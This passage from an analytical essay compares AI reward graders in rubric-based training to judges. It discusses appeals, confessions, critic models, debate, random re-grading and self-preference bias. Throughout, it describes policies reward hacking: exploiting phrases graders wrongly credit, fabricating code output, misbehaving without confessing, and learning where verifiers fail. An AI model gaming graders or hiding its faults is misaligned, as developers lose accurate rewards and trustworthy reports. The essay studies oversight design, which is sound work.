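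The proposal, however, keeps the two scores separate. The text of the appeal is rewarded only for its forecast, and the original work gets the corrected reward. A policy could then avoid losing anything on its forecasts by never appealing. To counter this, the developer would sometimes make the policy state its chance of winning an appeal it hadn't made, and penalise it if the stated chance was high. The developer would also plant tasks known to be impossible. The forced forecasts have to come at random because the policy might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those.

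Shavell's 2010 article shows how an honest forecast could decide which verifier hears an appeal. In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The review puts the chance of reversal at either 10% or 90%. If the starting chance is 25%, a full appeal has an expected benefit of only $62,500, which is less than it costs. But the review has an 18.75% chance of returning the 90% result, which would make a full appeal worth $125,000 more than it costs. The review's expected benefit is therefore 0.1875 × $125,000, or about $23,400, slightly more than its $20,000 cost. The same calculation for other starting chances shows that a case should end at once below about 23%, go to review between 23% and 69%, and go straight to a full appeal above that. A developer could set similar thresholds for a cheap and an expensive verifier, although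 the policy would then have an incentive to inflate its forecast to get a hearing.

### What an honest forecast is about

The Brier rule trains the policy to predict how the higher verifier will rule, as Holmes's bad man predicts how courts will rule. That ruling may be mistaken about whether the original verdict was wrong. Suppose the grader correctly refuses to count "a suitable amount" as a dose, and the policy appeals. If the higher verifier accepts that phrase 90% of the time, a forecast of 0.9 that the appeal will succeed has an expected loss of 0.09. A forecast of 0, which would be right on the merits, has an expected loss of 0.9.

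Appeals can also create false credits. About 61% of the weak medical grader's verdicts on the untrained policy's answers were deserved denials. If the policy appealed all of them and the higher verifier wrongly granted 11%, appeals would create as many false credits as there were false denials to correct. A penalty that deters bad appeals prevents this, but it stops working once the policy finds a kind of bad appeal that the verifier grants.

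Training would push towards those appeals, because the verifier that rules last now determines the reward. Liu and colleagues trained policies against a small judge, and the policies learned answers that also misled a much larger judge, though they never addressed it directly, as an appeal would address the higher verifier. The proposal suggests that the higher verifier form a preliminary view before reading the appeal, so that a third model can check whether the appeal's argument or its rhetoric changed the outcome. It also gives the higher verifier more computing time and access to past exploits, but acknowledges that nothing in the design checks the verifier at the top.

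These objections come from reasoning, since the proposal reports no experiment. There also seems to be no published test in which a policy appeals a rubric grader's verdicts during training.

### Confessions

A right of appeal may leave a false credit uncorrected when only the policy has the information that would reveal it. Egashira and colleagues' policy made up the number its code would have printed. A reader couldn't tell from the number alone that it was made up, and the policy could gain nothing by appealing against full marks.

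OpenAI described a method for obtaining such information in December 2025. After giving its answer, the model writes a second text, called a confession, that reports whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits affects the reward for the answer. The policy would therefore no longer lose 0.27 by appealing against its own false credit. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so they must have been fairly honest already.

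The August 2026 proposal gives confessions a larger role. The policy would state how likely a checker is to uphold its confession and how likely it is that the ordinary verifier detected the same fault. If the first probability is high and the second is low, the confession shows the developer a fault that the verifier probably missed. A higher verifier investigates when the confession and the ordinary verifier disagree. It also audits a small random share of the cases where both report that nothing is wrong.

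Under the proposal, a confession doesn't lower the answer's reward unless the ordinary verifier reports the same exploit. If only the confession reports it and the higher verifier confirms it, the developer penalises the ordinary verifier for missing it and adds the exploit to a list that the ordinary verifier can consult later. Training therefore still favours exploits that the ordinary verifier misses, at least until the list covers them. The confession's reward doesn't reinforce the answer, because the policy could otherwise learn to use exploits that are easy to confess. A risk acknowledged in the proposal is that if the same weights produce the answer and the confession, learning to predict what the verifier will miss could teach the policy where to cheat.

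Confessions are hard to use in rubric training because a policy that has never seen the rubric can't report that it failed a particular criterion. It might report that it gave no dose in milligrams. But in many of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found, the grader had inferred something the answer never mentioned, and the policy may have no information that the grader was checking for it.

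### Paying another model to object

The missing opponent could be another model, which reads the rubric, the answer and the verdicts and contests credits it classifies as false. The policy then doesn't have to report false credits in its own favor. If the opponent earns 1 point when a stronger panel agrees and loses $k$ points when it doesn't, contesting a credit has a positive expected score when the chance of success is above $k/(1+k)$, or 50% when $k$ is 1. The opponent would therefore tend to contest false credits and leave correct ones alone, just as a policy tends to appeal false denials and accept correct ones when Shavell's inequality holds.

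The opponent helps the panel by showing it which verdicts to check. Suppose the opponent contests 80% of the false yes verdicts and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. About 32% of the weak medical grader's yes verdicts were false before training, so 79% of the contested verdicts would be false. A panel that re-graded yes verdicts at random would have to check about two and a half times as many to find the same number of false ones. Under the strong grader, only about 16% of yes verdicts were false, so only 60% of the objections would be justified. A larger share of the opponent's objections is therefore groundless when the grader is better, even if the opponent is just as skilled.

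In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic of this general type by rewarding it for finding bugs that people had planted in code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. The nearest equivalent for rubrics is the attacking model in Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor*, which writes defective answers that pass every criterion. It runs before training begins, so it can't challenge what the policy learns later. No published work seems to have tested an opponent that contests credits throughout a rubric training run.

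Debate gives each side of a question an advocate. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, so each model can improve its chances by exposing the other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about long passages that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

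Those judges lacked information that the debaters could supply. A rubric grader already has the whole answer, so a debate about whether "a suitable amount" is a dose would reveal less. It could still help by making the judge consider the case against giving credit, which graders seem to neglect. If confident language sways the judge, both debaters can use it and the effects may cancel. But if the judge tends to read criteria broadly, only the side defending the credit benefits, so debate wouldn't remove that bias. Debating all 200 or so verdicts a second would also be very expensive, so a developer would have to choose which ones to debate.

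### Re-grading at random

An opponent that overlooks a type of false credit never appeals it to the panel, so the developer also needs checks that don't depend on anyone suspecting an error. Random re-grading is simple but expensive. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the stronger model cost 20 times as much as the training grader. At that price, re-grading 5% of answers doubles the grading bill.

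Correcting the mistakes that re-grading finds would achieve little on its own. Suppose an exploit earns a false bonus of 0.1, and the developer re-grades 5% of answers with a stronger model that catches the exploit four times out of five. The average bonus falls from 0.1 to 0.096. If training multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(bonus/β), then with β at 0.02 it would multiply them by about 122 instead of 148.

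To remove the advantage completely, the deduction for each caught exploit must also make up for the exploits that aren't caught. The deduction $P$ must satisfy 0.05 × 0.8 × $P$ = 0.1, so it is 2.5 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. A deduction this large distorts group-relative training. In a group of 16 otherwise similar answers, the punished answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get about +0.26 each. The spread of the group's rewards also rises to about 0.6. If it would normally be 0.1, real differences in quality among the other 15 answers now count for a sixth as much. Applying the deduction after dividing by the spread would avoid this.

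If the stronger model also accepts an exploit, no deduction can deter it, because it will never be caught. The developer needs a reviewer who misses different things, probably a person. If a physician read 300 random answers from late in a medical run, and 5% of them used an exploit, the physician would see it about 15 times. That is far too few for penalties on individual answers to work, but enough to notice the pattern and rewrite the criterion.

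## Who holds a grader to account

The physician who reads 300 answers and finds a bad habit reports to the developer, who decides whether to rewrite the criterion. Courts divide this work among people with different interests and give judges personal reasons to avoid mistakes.

### What a judge stands to lose

| Check on a judge | What the judge stands to lose | Effect on a grader with fixed weights |
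|---|---|---|
| Reversal by a higher court | The outcome the judge wanted | None on its next verdict |
| Reputation | Respect, and perhaps promotion | None |
| Recusal, or stepping aside from a case because of a personal stake | The case, or the judgment if the judge wrongly stays on | The developer can assign another grader |
| Discipline or removal | Duties or the post | The developer can replace the grader, which doesn't deter it beforehand |
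| Public hearings | The chance to be careless unobserved | None, unless an observer can make the developer act |

The threat of reversal can improve even decisions that nobody appeals, as Shavell shows in his 2006 article. Suppose the correct award in a lawsuit is $100,000 and an appeal costs either side $15,000. Neither side will appeal an award between $85,000 and $115,000. A judge who sympathises with defendants would like to award $60,000 but knows that the plaintiff would appeal and get $100,000. So the judge awards $85,000, which is $25,000 closer to the correct amount, and nobody appeals.

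The threat of reversal works even if reversal carries no penalty, because a reversed judge loses the preferred outcome. A penalty matters when the judge can't predict who will appeal, and a heavier penalty then brings the award closer to the correct figure.

Shavell compares appeals with random checks. Let $u(d)$ be how much the judge likes award $d$, $d^*$ the judge's favourite award and $d_S$ the correct one. If an inspector checks a share $p$ of decisions, corrects the wrong ones and imposes a penalty $k$ for each, the judge chooses the correct award when

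$$(1-p)\,[u(d^*)-u(d_S)] < pk$$

If getting the favourite award is worth 10 to the judge and the inspector checks 5% of decisions, the penalty must exceed 190 to deter the judge. Random checks also cost money even when every judge behaves well, whereas an effective threat of appeal costs nothing.

A grader's verdict does not depend on $k$. Apart from random variation, it is a function $g=f_\phi(x,y,z)$ of the prompt $x$, the answer $y$ and the criterion $z$, with the grader's weights $\phi$ held fixed. A penalty of 190 or of a million changes none of these. A developer could warn the grader in its instructions that a stronger model will review its verdicts, and this might change them, but the warning would have the same effect if no review ever took place.

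### Retraining instead of punishment

The nearest substitute for a sanction is to retrain the grader on its mistakes. In simplified form, one step is

$$\phi_{\text{new}}=\phi-\eta\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell\big(f_\phi(x,y,z),\,g^*\big)$$

where $g^*$ is the correct verdict, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\ell$ measures how far the grader's output is from $g^*$. Engineers call $\ell$ the "loss", although the grader doesn't lose anything it could have tried to keep.

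The hard part is obtaining $g^*$. A developer could take it from a panel of stronger models, but the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with medical experts no better than their strong grader did. Retraining that grader on the panel's verdicts might replace its mistakes with the panel's. People can supply independent labels, but slowly. A physician who needs a minute per verdict would take about 167 hours to label 10,000 of them. One medical training run produced about 26 million verdicts. Even a physician can't supply a correct label if the designers haven't decided what a criterion requires.

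The labels also have to cover answers the grader judged correctly, because a grader retrained only on answers it wrongly credited could learn to reject more answers regardless of their content. The labels should cover the policy's recent answers too.

The judge Shavell describes adjusts before anyone complains, but an AI grader is retrained only after somebody has found an error. Until then, the policy keeps learning from that error. The retrained grader will have its own weaknesses, which the policy can then exploit.

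### When the answer resembles the grader's own

Recusal keeps a judge who has a reason to favour one side from hearing the case. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a West Virginia judge should have stepped aside from a coal company's appeal because the company's chief executive had spent $3 million supporting his election. The Court didn't need to find that the judge was actually biased, because the risk of bias was serious enough to require recusal.

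Graders have no campaigns to finance, but many favour answers that they or related models wrote. Researchers call this self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it for yes-or-no criteria. They took criteria that an answer fails and counted how often a judge wrongly credits them, then calculated

$$\text{self-preference ratio}=\frac{\text{false-credit rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average false-credit rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

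A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In the instruction and coding tests, a program determined the correct verdicts. In the medical test, the reference was a majority vote of five models.

| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
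| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on code of the twelve judges tested, 97%, and also by far the highest ratio. Its errors were rare but heavily concentrated in its own favour. Strong models' mistakes may simply be harder to spot, so the researchers repeated the calculation within four bands of difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three bands and zero in the easiest. (In the instruction column, only Qwen's figure is clearly different from 1. Every judge in the table except GPT-5 also voted in the medical reference, which makes its own ratio there look smaller.)

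In the medical test, self-preference was stronger for criteria that penalise something and for those about emergency referrals. In the fever rubric, the aspirin criterion is of the first kind and the warning signs criterion is of the second.

Newer models show the tendency too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. They measured bias as the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank the model that wrote it gave. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the others ranked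 them around second, so its bias was only 0.97.

Ranks and scores can give opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This matters for training because the reward usually comes from scores or verdicts. The physician review is incomplete, so the study shows that judges disagree about their own answers but not who is right.

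Other evidence suggests the problem is smaller than these figures imply. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer to it from anyone, including itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this and found that only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these contained nearly 90% of the measured self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that its judges graded models from their own family more leniently.

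Hiding an author's name barely reduces the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges were apparently responding to something in the text, such as its style, which a developer can't remove without rewriting the answer.

Choosing a grader from a different model family is a closer equivalent to recusal. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family for evaluation only, but warns that the bias may persist because different companies' models learn from overlapping text. Mixed panels also help. In the instruction test, a majority vote across five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues attribute the reduction more to including accurate judges than to mixing families.

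Even complete separation would help training less than evaluation. Group-relative training subtracts any bonus that a grader gives to all of a related policy's answers. Self-preference does harm when some answers to a prompt resemble the grader's writing more than others do, because training then favours that style. This can happen with a policy from any family, and a policy unrelated to the grader may end up writing like it. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they haven't tested this in a training run. Mahmoud and colleagues used OpenAI graders and Qwen policies, so self-preference doesn't seem necessary to explain the false credits in those runs.

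When a developer compares finished models, nothing corrects for the bonus a grader gives its own answers. On the medical benchmark, GPT-5 gave itself a relative advantage of more than 4 points out of 100, which could change how leading models rank.

### One company in every role

US federal judges normally keep their posts for life, and Congress can't cut their pay, so a government that loses a case can't easily retaliate. A grader has no such protection. The company that writes the rubric may also choose the grader, train the policy and assess the result. If a strict grader makes progress look slow, the company can switch to a lenient one. This can happen without bad faith, because a team that tries several graders and keeps the one with the most encouraging results will tend to pick a lenient one.

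When one organization fills every role, a misunderstanding can also go unnoticed. If the same people wrote the criterion "gives a dose" and assess the finished model, they may overlook the same vague answers both times. Using separate models doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' three panel members, GPT-5.4, came from OpenAI, as did both graders. If they shared a blind spot, some false credits would have gone uncounted.

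Developers disclose some of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations run before the model's release. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in a third-party summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Opus 4.6 served as a grader and transcript reviewer for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview for favouritism. According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, telling the model that Claude had written a transcript raised the rating it gave by less than 0.2 points out of 10. That is reassuring about labels, but the test on physicians' questions found most of the bias when judges had no labels.

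Anthropic added a competitor's model, GPT-5, as a second grader in its test of political even-handedness. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders sometimes disagreed under the same instructions, possibly because Claude put more weight on whether paired answers were comparable in substance and presentation. A reader who saw only one grader's results wouldn't have known that the choice of grader mattered.

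These disclosures mainly concern graders that assess a finished model, though the Mythos Preview card also has a section on training transcripts, where Anthropic looks for signs that the model is aware of the grader but doesn't say so. Anthropic's February 2026 system card also has sections on outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. But an outside team can test a model's behaviour without seeing the grader that trained it. To inspect the grading, the team would need the grader, its instructions, the rubrics, and samples of answers and verdicts from several points in training. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulation could help researchers get the technical access they need to evaluate AI systems.

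### Who is entitled to an explanation

In court, the parties have the first claim to an explanation. A litigant can demand a fair hearing because the judgment affects their interests and rights. People disagree about whether an AI policy has interests that could support a similar claim, but there is a case for checking graders either way, because training also affects people.

If training has made vague dosing advice more common, a parent who asks about a child's fever receives the result of thousands of verdicts without seeing the rubric or the grader. The company can lose customers or be ordered to pay damages, so Shavell's argument about appeals fits it better than the grader. But these risks influence the company only if people recognise errors and can complain about them. A parent may notice that an answer gives no dose, but probably won't notice a wrong dose stated with confidence.

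The public's claim is about who makes the rules. Kolt and colleagues note that developers usually write the specifications for their own models. Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that a company's constitution for its model lacks a connection to any political community. He compares the constitution to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions much as a court would but gets its authority from Facebook.

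Abiri proposes a public constitution that developers would have to use when training advanced models in a given country. After a campaign of public education, many people would contribute ideas, a small group would draft the text in relative privacy, and the public would debate and ratify it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), he adds that people should be able to challenge decisions and get an impartial review.

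Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, which is different from performing well. He cites survey research in China in which legal form alone made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate. He therefore warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which a company publishes rules and holds consultations that don't constrain it.

Letting the public write the principles doesn't ensure that a reward grader will apply them as intended. Suppose citizens ratify the principle that medical advice must be specific enough to act on. If the grader accepts an answer that recommends "a suitable amount", training reinforces a looser standard than the one the citizens approved. Abiri proposes translating publicly written rules into a model's instructions and auditing the model against them. For a reward grader, the audit would have to include its verdicts,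 since it can misapply a principle that its instructions state correctly. Publishing a sample of graded answers would at least let people see how the grader applies the principle.

A misreading is harder to correct after release. Abiri points out that constantly retraining deployed models isn't technically or economically feasible, which limits what a court could order. An inspection during training could make correction cheaper.

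### Easier to test than a judge

In some ways, outsiders could check a grader far more thoroughly than they can check a judge. They could rerun a grader on the same case any number of times, with one fact changed and no memory of earlier runs, whereas a judge asked to decide a case again would remember the first hearing.

If a fever answer states a correct dose by body weight, an inspector can delete the dose or replace it with "a suitable amount", and the verdict on that criterion should change from yes to no. Adding a sentence that praises the answer should change nothing. If the praise turns a no into a yes, the inspector has found a bias. Grading can vary from one reading to the next, so each version needs several runs, but at the medical training run's rate of 200 verdicts a second, 10,000 test verdicts would take only 50 seconds.

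The developer can do all this before the grader affects any policy, and can replace a bad grader at once, whereas a legal system that appoints a bad judge may have to wait years for a vacancy. On these points a grader is easier to hold to a standard than a judge, even though penalties can't deter it.

But a test before training covers only the kinds of answer that the starting policy writes, and even a large test can miss rare answers that training will favour because they earn false credit. Suppose one in 100,000 of the starting policy's answers contains an exploit. A test on 3,000 answers has a 97% chance of missing it, while a million answers written during training would include about ten examples even if the exploit never became more common. With a false bonus of 0.1 and a drift penalty of $\beta=0.01$, the exploit could end up in about 18% of answers.

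Changing one fact at a time helps only if the inspector thinks of the right change, and training may produce a phrase that nobody thought to test. Inspectors therefore need to repeat their tests during training, using answers that the policy has just written.
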